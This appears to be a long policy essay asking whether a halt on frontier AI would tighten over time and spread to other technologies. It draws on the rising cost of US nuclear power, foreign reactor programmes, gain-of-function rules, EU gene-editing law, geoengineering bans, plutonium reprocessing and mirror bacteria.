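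New safety requirements made nuclear power expensive mainly because many of them applied to plants already under construction. Regulators introduced them in the early 1970s as the public became more worried about reactor safety. Engineers had to redesign buildings whose walls were already standing, and crews sometimes had to chip out concrete they had poured. Companies tried to protect themselves by adding features that no rule yet required, and some of the rules they expected were never introduced.

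Small problems took longer to fix. A supervisor who found that two pipes collided would once have moved one of them a few inches. Under the new system he had to ask engineers at head office, who reran their calculations for vibration and earthquakes while the pipefitters waited. According to a study that Cohen cites, regulation also increased the steel in a plant of the same output by 41 per cent between the early and late 1970s, the concrete by 27 per cent, the piping by 50 per cent and the cable by 36 per cent.

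All this made projects take longer. The engineering firm United Engineers, which tracked costs for the Department of Energy, estimated that the time between starting a project and breaking ground rose from 16 months in 1967 to 54 months in 1980, and that the time from breaking ground to testing rose from 42 months to 70. Opponents of particular plants added to the delay. At the permit hearings, they held up the Shoreham plant on Long Island for three years. After the plant was completed, local officials refused to take part in evacuation exercises that the NRC required, and it never entered commercial service.

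Delay is expensive because the owner pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. If a company spends a total of *K* in equal yearly amounts over *T* years, at an interest rate *r*, the bill on completion is

*K* × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) / (*rT*)

At 10 per cent interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would cost $1.22 billion if construction took five years and $1.78 billion if it took twelve. Overnight cost excludes interest, so it does not capture the effect of construction delays, one of the main ways regulation could make a plant more expensive.

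### Did ratcheting quadruple the cost?

Cohen concludes that regulatory ratcheting quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, a figure he gets by multiplying two effects. Between 1971 and 1980, the expected time for a project grew from 7 years to 12, which he says roughly doubled the final cost. The cost of labour and materials also roughly doubled over that period, after adjusting for inflation.

The doubling that Cohen attributes to delay depends heavily on inflation, though he describes the quadrupling as "quite aside from the effects of inflation". He writes that without inflation, the charges for rising prices and interest would have had little impact on the cost. In one of his examples, a company pays 15 per cent interest while prices rise 12 per cent a year, which is a real interest rate of about 3 per cent. At that rate, by the formula above, stretching a project from 7 years to 12 adds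 about 8 per cent to its real cost. Real rates were higher in the early 1980s, but even a real rate of 8 per cent would add only about 24 per cent. In constant money, the cost therefore rises to between 2.2 and 2.5 times its original level, rather than four times.

That still assumes that regulation caused all the real growth in labour and materials, which Cohen's own data give reason to doubt. United Engineers published separate estimates for typical nuclear plants and for a small group with the lowest costs. Between 1976 and 1988, the cost of a typical nuclear plant, excluding interest, rose 13.6 per cent a year, compared with 8.4 per cent for the cheapest group, 7.7 per cent for coal plants and 5.7 per cent for prices in general. If those rates held for all twelve years, the typical nuclear plant became about 2.4 times as expensive in real terms, while the cheapest nuclear plants became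 only 35 per cent more expensive and coal plants 25 per cent.

The best plants had the same regulator as the typical plant and paid the same prices for the same equipment, but they spent less than half as much on labour per kilowatt. The largest differences were in engineering and supervision. Cohen's explanation is that rule changes did the most harm when they came in the middle of construction, so a project's luck with timing mattered. That is plausible, but the comparison also shows that a well-run project could absorb much of what the NRC required, so strict rules alone can't explain the typical plant's costs.

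### Poor management and the 30 per cent figure

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the causes more directly by dividing the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and comparing 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase.

In 1988 the people who compiled the cost data blamed regulation for the rise in indirect costs, even though these include items such as engineers' salaries, which aren't safety equipment. They cited the spread of safety rules, redesign and rework in response to them, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the low morale that all this produced. Their explanation is close to Cohen's. It is a judgement by people who knew the industry, but they did not measure how much each cause contributed.

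Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure this, but only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with the work, and about another 30 per cent to research and redesign. They attributed most of the rest to what they call "worsening despite doing", a decline in workers' performance that no rule required.

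The 30 per cent figure is a poor guide to the effect of regulation on a whole plant. The building accounted for only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and four-fifths of the increase in its cost came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. The new design was adopted partly for safety, since it could cool itself in an emergency with less help from operators, but the study counts the change as research. Safety therefore probably accounted for more than 30 per cent of the building's cost increase, and nobody has made an equally careful estimate for the rest of the plant.

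The fall in productivity on site is harder to blame on the NRC. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount that steelworkers on the containment building installed per hour fell by 40 per cent, and the amount that concrete workers installed fell by 50 per cent. American construction in general also became less productive, but the decline was five to six times faster in nuclear construction. Interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded, or the schedules of different trades clashed. Some of the clashes must have come from redesigns that the NRC had forced on a project, but the missing tools were usually the company's own fault.

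High interest rates and weak demand made slow projects even more expensive. Nuclear plants ordered during the 1970s took 14 years on average to begin commercial operation, compared with 4 for coal plants, according to Resources' *A Renaissance for US Nuclear Power?* American electricity demand grew about 7 per cent a year until 1973 and much more slowly afterwards. Many utilities found they had ordered more power than they needed, so some slowed construction or cancelled plants. American companies also built many one-off designs, so lessons from one site were often little use at the next.

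Rule changes were probably the largest single cause of the rise in American nuclear costs after about 1970, although the evidence doesn't show what percentage of the rise they caused. Badly organised projects then made each change cost far more than necessary.

### Before and after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. If the accident caused most of the rise in costs, nuclear power would be an example of regulators reacting to a disaster. If costs were already rising fast before the accident, it would be a better example of regulation ratcheting up without a disaster.

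Much of the American nuclear industry's trouble came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities placed the last order that led to a finished plant before the long gap in construction in 1974. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) note in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that utilities had made 40 per cent of all their cancellations before the accident. Cohen thinks the safety improvements that followed directly from the accident added only a few per cent to costs.

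No source gives an agreed figure for how much of the cost increase came before 1979, but the Millstone plants in Connecticut allow a rough estimate. In 2020 dollars, using Cohen's figures, the first reactor cost about $1,000 per kilowatt in 1971, the second about $2,350 in 1975 and the third about $7,850 in 1986. The cost more than doubled in the first four years and then more than tripled, but in dollars only about a fifth of the total increase had happened by 1975. The first Millstone reactor was also a turnkey sale, which exaggerates the early rise, but the estimate leaves out the further rise between 1975 and the 1979 accident.

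The Three Mile Island accident clearly made things worse for plants under construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the productivity of nuclear construction workers fell steeply between 1979 and 1980. But not every project suffered equally. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. A post on Koomey's website, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, argues that new orders might not have returned even without the accident, because the industry's other problems would have remained.

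Public worry therefore started the ratchet, and the accident led to further tightening. This makes the case more relevant to AI than if a disaster had started the ratchet. A government could start tightening the rules of an AI halt because voters had become more afraid, even if no AI system had caused serious harm since the halt began.

### France, South Korea and China

If American regulation caused most of the rise, countries with steadier regulators should have avoided it. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors built. They found much milder increases in many countries than in the United States, and some declines. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

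Koomey and colleagues disputed both the data and the conclusion. They argued that overnight costs leave out interest and so hide the added cost of long construction times. They also argued that the early American demonstration reactors were too small and too different from modern reactors to be compared with them, and that the French figures came from a government audit that had left out about €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs. In the modern period, they said, only South Korea's costs fell.

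The critics also complained that nobody could check the data, though the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three authors worked, has since put the figures online. Their objection about interest is the strongest for anyone who wants the full cost of delay. The two groups disagree mainly about whether nuclear power is inherently expensive, and neither disputes that costs in the United States rose unusually fast.

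France is the most useful comparison because, unlike the United States, it had stable rules and a single state-owned utility, EDF, that ordered reactors in large batches of the same design. Arnulf Grubler reconstructed the costs from yearly spending totals, since figures for individual reactors were not public, and tested 24 sets of assumptions. Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, found that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after inflation. The journal version, Grubler (2010), *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, calls this "negative learning by doing". Liu and colleagues put the increase at twofold or more.

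Grubler thinks safety played only a small part in the rising cost of French reactors. The engineers wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted French components, and the atomic energy agency wanted its own design to replace the American one that France had licensed. With each change, some of the experience from earlier plants no longer applied. Reactors in the first series took an average of 63 months to build, and those in the last, an entirely French design, took 126. Liu says French costs stayed fairly stable within a single design.

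So costs can at least double without an American-style regulatory ratchet, just because engineers keep making reactors bigger and more complicated. American engineers were doing the same, so some of the American increase would probably have happened under any regulator. But the French increase was much smaller, and Grubler thinks France's stable rules and single skilled buyer held costs down.

South Korea did even better. It began with large imported reactors and later developed its own, and one company designs, builds and runs them all. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that overnight cost fell by about 40 per cent from the first reactor to the latest. The figures come from that company and have not been independently audited, and the think tank IFP notes that some experts doubt them for this reason.

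Liu and colleagues assembled Chinese construction costs from news reports, statistical yearbooks and the environmental assessments that builders must file. They found that costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed about the same since. They give a current range of $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt. AEI cites the same research for a figure of about $1,300 for the newest reactors, which is below Liu's range and probably too low. Chinese firms typically finish a reactor in five to six years.

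Liu attributes the fall in Chinese costs mainly to local firms replacing foreign suppliers. He found little sign that builders became faster with experience. They got better at putting up the structure but slower at installing the equipment, which kept becoming more complex. The same Chinese design costs about twice as much when China builds it in Pakistan. Stable regulation helped, but so did cheap state loans and a guaranteed market, so it's impossible to tell from the Chinese record what stable rules would have achieved alone.

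China's experience shows that stricter safety standards need not make costs rise indefinitely. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China moved to safer and more complicated reactor designs. The first reactors of each new type were slow and expensive to build, but the government settled on the designs and kept ordering them. American builders in the 1970s, by contrast, faced standards that kept changing during construction.

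### Attempts to loosen the rules

Cohen's claim that American nuclear rules were "only tightened, never loosened" was already slightly too strong when he published it. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that generally required it to show that a new demand on an existing plant would substantially improve safety and justify its cost. In 1989 it created a combined licence, which let a company settle most disputes before construction began instead of fighting them again when the plant was ready.

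Vogtle 3 and 4 used the combined licence and still became the most expensive reactors in American history. The country had hardly built a reactor for decades when work started, and better procedures could not replace the suppliers and experienced crews it had lost. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and a similar project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines. The South Carolina owners abandoned their project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

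Congress tried again with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 after large majorities in both parties voted for it. The act cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for licensing, set faster schedules for some applications, and told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The NRC adopted a new statement in January 2025.

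In May 2025 President Trump went much further with an executive order on the NRC. He told the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider ALARA and the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do harm, and to revise all its regulations by November 2026. The next month he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, after about a year and a half and well ahead of the original schedule. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, decided to drop ALARA from his department's rules, which are separate from the NRC's.

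In November 2025, the British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported that overlapping regulators and excessive caution had made Britain one of the most expensive places in the world to build reactors. One of its examples was the cost of protecting fish at the Hinkley Point C plant, roughly £700 million. The taskforce made 47 recommendations, including a single commission to make final decisions, and the government accepted them in principle.

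These reforms show that the chance of loosening, *q* in the earlier model, was low for nuclear power for a long time, but not zero. About fifty years passed between the first big tightening and a serious attempt to reverse it, which came only when governments wanted more clean electricity and technology companies wanted power for data centres. Reviews are already faster, but there is no evidence yet of lower costs, because no commercial plant has gone from application to operation under the new rules.

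### What this implies for an AI halt

Nuclear power supports the second step of the argument against a halt. Rules tightened for years in response to public fear, and if Cohen is right, no new evidence of danger justified most of the changes. The industry was large and well connected but could not stop them. Opponents of a halt are also right that the damage can outlast the rules. A country that allowed frontier training again after thirty years might find, as the builders of Vogtle did, that the people who knew how to do the work had retired.

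The comparison with AI is weaker on how regulation causes damage. Nuclear rules were so costly because they changed while companies were building enormous structures with borrowed money. Changing software costs an AI developer far less than moving a concrete wall costs a builder, and a training run takes months, while a reactor could take a decade. Under a complete halt, there would be no half-finished projects to disrupt. The nuclear case is closer to the last of Barnett's three routes, in which frontier development stays legal but regulators keep adding conditions. The United States never banned nuclear power, and the government kept promoting it while the NRC made it harder to build.

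The nuclear case also took place within one industry. ALARA applies to hospitals and laboratories that use radioactive materials, but they deal with the same hazard, and the principle came from general radiation protection rather than from reactors. Other laws and agencies governed coal plants, aircraft and computers, and the cost records of nuclear plants contain no evidence that the NRC's standards spread to them.

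## How rules for one technology come to cover another

American nuclear rules stayed within the nuclear industry, but other rules have spread from one technology to another. A legislature may define the technology it is regulating too broadly, or a court may apply an old definition to a new invention. Agencies can widen their mandates, other legislatures can copy a law, and campaigners who have won restrictions on one technology can seek them for another. When two technologies need the same material, rules on that material also tend to affect both. An AI halt could spread to other technologies by any of these routes, but each would require different things to happen first.

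### A broad definition: gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies the term to any genetic change that does this, including changes that occur in nature. Governments worry only about the small part of this research that could make a disease more dangerous, and American officials have spent more than a decade trying to define it.

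In October 2014 the Obama administration began with a narrow pause on new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The pause halted 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later let ten of them continue. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began to review risky proposals one at a time.

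The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out that universities had already prepared to follow NIH's instructions for the Biden policy when NIH dropped them.

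Trump's order defined dangerous research by seven possible outcomes rather than by naming particular viruses. These outcomes included easier transmission, resistance to drugs, and the ability to infect new species. Research counted only if officials also judged that it could cause significant harm to society.

Scientists and critics soon disagreed about how much ordinary research this definition covered. In June 2025 NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for some foreign projects and suspend others, and in July it suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease and regards the projects as basic science. NIH's deputy director listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. Drug resistance is central to tuberculosis research, so the new definition could easily cover work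 that the 2014 pause did not.

Other critics thought the government was doing too little. The magazine Reason (2025) reported in September that officials had missed their deadlines for the new rules and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses. Both complaints could be right, because officials who have to predict an experiment's outcome can stop harmless work and overlook dangerous work under the same definition.

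The suspended and listed awards together were less than half a per cent of the roughly 50,000 that NIH funds. They were a larger share of its research on infectious disease, and a scientist who loses a grant for a year may have to dismiss trained staff. Still, the order did not stop research on cancer or heart disease.

The final policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of high-risk research, and sends projects that might meet it to an independent review body. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the main change is the move from a limited list of pathogens to a test of possible consequences. Infectious-disease experts told Infection Control Today that the limits could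 leave the country less prepared for an outbreak (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).

The ban affects few scientists, but many more have to do the paperwork. Every institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field against the definition. Lead researchers must state in writing whether each proposal falls under it, even if the work could never cause an epidemic, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. The suspended projects remain on hold until NIH issues detailed instructions. NIH promises these within 120 days in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), although the policy allows agencies 180.

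An AI halt would spread to other kinds of AI if legislators banned any system that "could cause serious harm". A company that made scan-reading software for hospitals might never need a licence, but it would have to prove that. Legislators could avoid most of this by using a compute threshold, which would apply the rule only to systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. A company knows how much computation it has bought, so it can tell whether the law covers it without predicting what its software might do.

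Officials could also have used the biology policy, which covers pathogens, to restrict AI, but they mostly did not. Research done entirely on computers remains eligible for federal money unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The group could recommend restrictions later.

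### A court's reading of an old definition: gene-edited crops

In 2001 the European Union adopted a directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which it defined as organisms whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally". Anyone who wants to sell a GMO must get approval after a risk assessment, then label the product and monitor it. The directive exempted mutagenesis, which changes an organism's own genes without adding foreign ones. Plant breeders had long used radiation and chemicals to do this. About a decade after the directive was adopted, scientists developed gene-editing tools that could change a chosen point in a plant's DNA, and it was unclear whether the exemption covered them.

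Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other groups took the question to court. They were mainly concerned about crops bred to survive weedkillers. On 25 July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption covered only techniques with "a long safety record", a phrase from the directive's introduction. Gene-edited crops therefore came under the GMO rules.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) gives two reasons why new mutagenesis techniques might be as risky as inserting foreign genes: they could achieve the same effects, and they could produce new varieties far faster than older mutagenesis. The judges concluded that exempting the new techniques would defeat the directive's purpose and fail to respect the precautionary principle.

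SCI's *Shock ruling on gene editing* reports that most plant scientists had expected the opposite ruling. Johnathan Napier, a crop scientist, complained that the rules covered a plant with one deliberate mutation but exempted one with thousands of random mutations caused by chemicals. Another scientist, who had grown an edited cabbage, remarked that it had become a GMO overnight without changing, according to EU Law Analysis (2018).

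Napier's comparison is a good argument against treating a single edit as unnatural. It is weaker against the judges' point about speed, because a breeder who can choose a mutation can introduce harmful traits faster, as well as useful ones. But the judges knew only that the risks might be similar, and they chose restriction despite that uncertainty.

The best figures on the damage come from the seed industry. Jorasch (2020), in *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques*, reports that the trade association Euroseeds surveyed 62 plant-breeding companies. About 40 per cent of small and medium-sized companies, and a third of large ones, had stopped or reduced their work on gene editing and similar techniques after the ruling. All the large companies had shifted product development towards markets outside the EU.

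Those figures need some caution. Only about six of the companies were large, so a third of them is two companies. Euroseeds wanted looser rules and ran the survey to supply evidence to the European Commission, which was reviewing the law. About half of the smaller companies kept at least some projects at the same level, partly because they could use gene editing to study plants without selling edited ones. Even so, the ruling very likely reduced investment, since a breeder of a minor vegetable could rarely earn back the cost of GMO approval.

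EU governments asked for a review in 2019. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO rules were not fit for many gene-edited plants, and proposed a new law in July 2023. The rules were also hard to enforce, because laboratories cannot always tell an edited plant from one that has the same mutation by chance.

On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved the new law by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), puts gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants that nature or ordinary breeding could have produced are exempt from the GMO rules once officials have checked that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes remain under those rules, as do all edited plants designed to tolerate weedkillers.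 The farmers who went to court therefore kept much of the control they originally wanted.

The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission will not apply it until 17 July 2028. The old rules remain until then, so the 2018 ruling will have governed gene-edited crops for almost ten years. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, also note that the EU has no separate route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. Legislators left them out because they thought scientists knew less about the risks.

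The directive's definition of an organism also covered certain vaccines and gene therapies, so companies that wanted to test them on patients needed approval under the GMO rules as well as the rules for medicines. In July 2020 the EU waived the GMO requirements for trials of Covid-19 treatments and vaccines. Governments loosened the requirements within months because they urgently wanted these products, while plant breeders had to wait years.

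A court could extend an AI halt if the law had a broad protective purpose and developers invented a method that lawmakers had not foreseen. Suppose a law banned very large training runs, and a company connected many small models into a system as capable as the best banned ones. Judges might apply the ban to the company if they followed the law's purpose, but not if they followed the stated number. Covering a system that capable would only keep the halt effective. Judges would be spreading the halt to other AI if they also covered small models that posed no such danger.

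### An agency that widens its mandate

The American rules on e-cigarettes are a good example of an agency extending its authority. In 1996 the FDA claimed power over tobacco under its existing law on drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000. In 2009 Congress passed a law giving the agency power over cigarettes, a few similar products, and any other tobacco products it chose to add. In 2016 the FDA added e-cigarettes, which hardly anyone had used in 1996.

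E-cigarettes came under federal tobacco law because manufacturers made their nicotine from tobacco. Some then switched to synthetic nicotine to escape the law, and in 2022 Congress extended it to nicotine from any source. The FDA and Congress acted deliberately, and their decisions were not very surprising, since e-cigarettes served the same users as cigarettes and carried some of the same risks.

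An AI regulator could expand in the same way if the law let it add new kinds of system or lower the compute threshold. Without such a clause, an American regulator would find it hard to expand, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. A company could now ask a judge to decide the meaning afresh. This weakens Hanson's prediction that an AI agency would come to cover most software and hardware, at least in the United States. But a law halting AI would probably let its regulator add systems, because a fixed threshold would become outdated as algorithms improved. A safer design would let the regulator add only models that reached a stated level of capability.

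### A law that other legislatures copy: geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet. In 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances into the air with the express purpose of "affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". The word "weather" could also cover cloud seeding, an older technique of releasing particles into clouds to produce more rain or snow.

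Florida passed a similar ban in 2025, adding "climate" to the list and allowing fines of up to $100,000. It also repealed its old system of licences for weather modification, so its ban almost certainly includes cloud seeding. Louisiana passed a ban the same year, and legislators in many other states introduced bills with much the same wording. Some supporters believed in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft secretly spray the population with chemicals.

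These bans have spread most easily to states that gave up little by adopting them. Tennessee had no large geoengineering projects and did not depend on cloud seeding for water. Utah and Idaho pay for cloud seeding because they need the snow, so a similar ban there would face opposition from farmers and water managers.

The wording also limited the bans. Tennessee's law bans releasing chemicals into the air only when the express purpose is to change temperature, weather or sunlight, so it does not forbid power stations to emit smoke or farmers to spray crops from aircraft.

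AI restrictions could spread in this way if a state or country without frontier developers copied another's halt but defined its scope more vaguely. Its legislators would gain publicity without losing a large employer, and local universities might not realise until later how much the ban covered. Local moratoria on data centres already spread from one place to another. But nearly every state has businesses that use AI, so legislators have more reason to read the definition than they had with cloud seeding.

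### Campaigners who move to a new target

Campaign organisations can reuse their staff, donors and skills for a new cause. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, and turned to birth defects once a vaccine had made polio rare.

The ETC Group, a small organisation that campaigns on technology and farming, has opposed several technologies that have little in common. In the late 1990s it opposed crops engineered to produce sterile seeds. A few years later it called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials, and it then campaigned against synthetic biology and geoengineering. Its members object less to any particular hazard than to powerful companies controlling new technologies, an objection that can be applied to almost any invention.

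Its results were mixed. The countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, made non-binding decisions advising against approval of the sterile-seed crops in 2000 and against most geoengineering in 2010. Campaigners could use the same forum twice because both technologies might affect wildlife. No government adopted the moratorium on nanomaterials. A campaign can easily move to a new technology, but it needs an institution with authority over that technology.

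Members of Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, destroyed genetically modified crops in the 1990s. When breeders later developed new techniques, the union could ask judges to apply the existing GMO directive to them rather than campaign for a new law.

Whether a campaign for an AI halt would go on to oppose distant technologies depends on its argument. People who fear human extinction have few other technologies to oppose. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, has also supported work on the dangers of engineered organisms. This is evidence that concern about catastrophe moves between fields, but here it moved to another possible catastrophe rather than to technology in general. A trade union that won a halt to protect office jobs could more easily go on to oppose warehouse robots and driverless lorries. Barnett's worry about people joining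 a pause for economic reasons is therefore also a reason to worry about spread, mostly to other AI and linked technologies.

### A shared material: plutonium

Used fuel from a nuclear power station contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate. Power companies once expected to make new fuel from this plutonium, but governments can also use it in bombs. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

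The test made American leaders doubt that reprocessing could stay purely civilian. President Ford announced in October 1976 that reprocessing should not go ahead until the world could control the danger. On 7 April 1977 President Carter promised to "defer indefinitely the commercial reprocessing and recycling of the plutonium" from American power stations. He refused federal support for a reprocessing plant at Barnwell in South Carolina, although its private owners had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The NRC stopped considering licences for recycled plutonium fuel later that year.

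President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the owners abandoned Barnwell two years later, and the United States still has no commercial reprocessing. Critics can cite reprocessing as an industry that never recovered from a short ban, but its economics were also poor because uranium had become cheap and Reagan would not subsidise the plant. France and Britain kept reprocessing fuel, but with heavy state involvement, so their experience does not show that a private American industry would have succeeded.

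Fear of nuclear weapons led Carter to restrict the parts of civil nuclear power that made or separated plutonium, while he continued to support the rest. He also tried to cancel an experimental reactor designed to produce more plutonium, although Congress kept funding it until 1983. He did not stop ordinary power stations, and he promised to increase the American supply of enriched uranium for them.

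A halt on AI could affect other technologies through the supply of specialised chips. A government could restrict the training of frontier models by restricting these chips, but scientists can also use them to forecast the weather or search for new drugs. The restriction would affect that research as soon as a laboratory could not buy the chips it needed, even if no one changed the definition of AI or campaigned for new rules. Officials could reduce the harm by licensing approved users, though the laboratories would have to show what they were using the chips for.

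### Mirror bacteria and a deliberately narrow line

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but life normally uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which no one has yet made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and called on researchers not to create it.

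The group included scientists who had hoped to build a mirror cell. They asked funders to refuse such projects unless there was strong evidence that the organisms would be safe, but they wanted chemists to keep working on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could become long-lasting medicines. As with the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, scientists were proposing limits on their own field.

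Scientists have argued since then about where the limit should be. Some want to stop earlier, before researchers develop the parts that would make a mirror organism much easier to build. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who works on mirror-image molecules, has argued against stopping that research. An earlier limit would give more protection, because anyone who misused the science would have more work left to do. It would also restrict more useful chemistry, though nobody can say exactly how much.

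A footnote in the U.S. Government policy of July 2026 adds the creation of mirror organisms to the dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. The policy does not mention mirror-image molecules, so chemists can still apply for grants to study them. It also leaves privately funded work legal, because banning that would require a new law.

The main uncertainty comes from the policy's other category, research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes. A reviewer reading this broadly could send work on mirror-image molecules to the independent review body, and the chemists would have to explain why their molecules were not a step towards an organism. NIH had not issued its detailed instructions by early October 2026. The scientists' narrow proposal is now part of a much broader policy, and its future limits depend partly on how officials interpret wording that was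 not written for mirror chemistry.

A narrow limit was also easier to accept for mirror bacteria than it would be for AI. The bacteria are probably at least a decade away, no company sells them, and most of the benefits come from molecules that remain legal. Companies already earn billions from AI models, and many of the hoped-for benefits depend on making those models more capable.

### Near and distant technologies

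In nearly all these cases, the restriction spread to a technology closely related to its first target. Gene editing and older genetic modification both alter DNA, so the judges could use one definition for both. Reprocessing plants separate the same plutonium that bombs contain. Cloud seeding and solar geoengineering both release particles into the sky, and a legislator could ban both with the word "weather". Restrictions also spread more easily when the two technologies share a regulator, because its staff already have the forms, inspectors and legal powers to handle the second.

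These cases cannot show how often rules spread, because people remember the rules that did. Some bans on human cloning also covered the related work of cloning embryos for research, but fertility treatment continued to grow in countries that had them. European regulators were willing to judge gene editing differently when doctors used it to treat serious illness. In February 2024 the EU approved a gene-editing treatment for two inherited blood disorders, while its GMO rules still covered crops edited with the same tool.

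A general principle can apply to more technologies than a legal definition of one technology. The EU's treaties make the precautionary principle part of its environmental policy, and officials have applied it to chemicals, pesticides and crops. But the treaty principle was general from the start and did not develop from a ban on one technology. An AI halt could spread precautionary regulation this way if lawmakers wrote the strong form of the principle into law for all powerful technologies, rather than for frontier AI alone.

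An unusually large number of technologies are closely related to AI, because nearly every industry depends on computing. It would be much harder to extend an AI law to reactors or medicines, which have their own regulators and are covered by laws that use few of the same terms. Critics who expect AI rules to slow those fields too have to argue mainly that attitudes would change, which could make officials more cautious even if the laws stayed the same.

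## Whether people and governments are cautious in general or about particular technologies

An AI halt would make officials more cautious about reactors or medicines only if caution about one technology comes partly from a general attitude to new technology, and a halt would strengthen that attitude. Critics of a halt usually offer evidence for the first condition and assume the second.

### Theories of general caution

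Psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people judge a hazard less by how many deaths it causes than by how much they dread it and how unfamiliar it seems. Many people who fear nuclear power accept the radiation from a medical X-ray. A dreaded technology can also acquire a stigma, which makes people avoid anything that reminds them of it. In the 1980s, hospitals and manufacturers dropped the word "nuclear" from the name of what is now called magnetic resonance imaging to avoid the stigma of nuclear power, even though the scan involves no radioactivity. That stigma did not extend to personal computers, which millions of people bought in the same decade.

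The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how alarm can feed on itself, a process they called an availability cascade. After a vivid event, people think a risk is large because examples come easily to mind. They talk about it, which brings the examples to other people's minds, and those with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking heartless. Politicians then act on a fear that may have little evidence behind it.

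One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Alar, a chemical that American apple growers used. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2012), which discusses a book on risk regulation, an environmental group's exaggerated report on Alar alarmed the American public but had little effect on European consumers. A cascade can therefore make people very afraid of one product in one place. Kuran and Sunstein's theory would need a further step to explain why the same people would then fear a different product.

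Some economic historians attribute modern growth partly to changes in attitudes. Joel Mokyr points to a belief, which spread among educated Europeans before the Industrial Revolution, that knowledge of nature could improve ordinary life. Deirdre McCloskey gives much of the credit to people starting to talk with respect about merchants and inventors, whom they had once looked down on. If growth depends on such attitudes, damage to them could slow every industry at once. But the changes Mokyr and McCloskey describe took generations and had many causes, so their work gives little reason to expect that a ban on one technology would reverse them.

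The investor Peter Thiel thinks technology outside computing has largely stagnated since about 1970, partly because nuclear weapons and the environmental warnings of that period made people afraid of technology. He has applied the same idea to AI, warning that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government that stops technology altogether.

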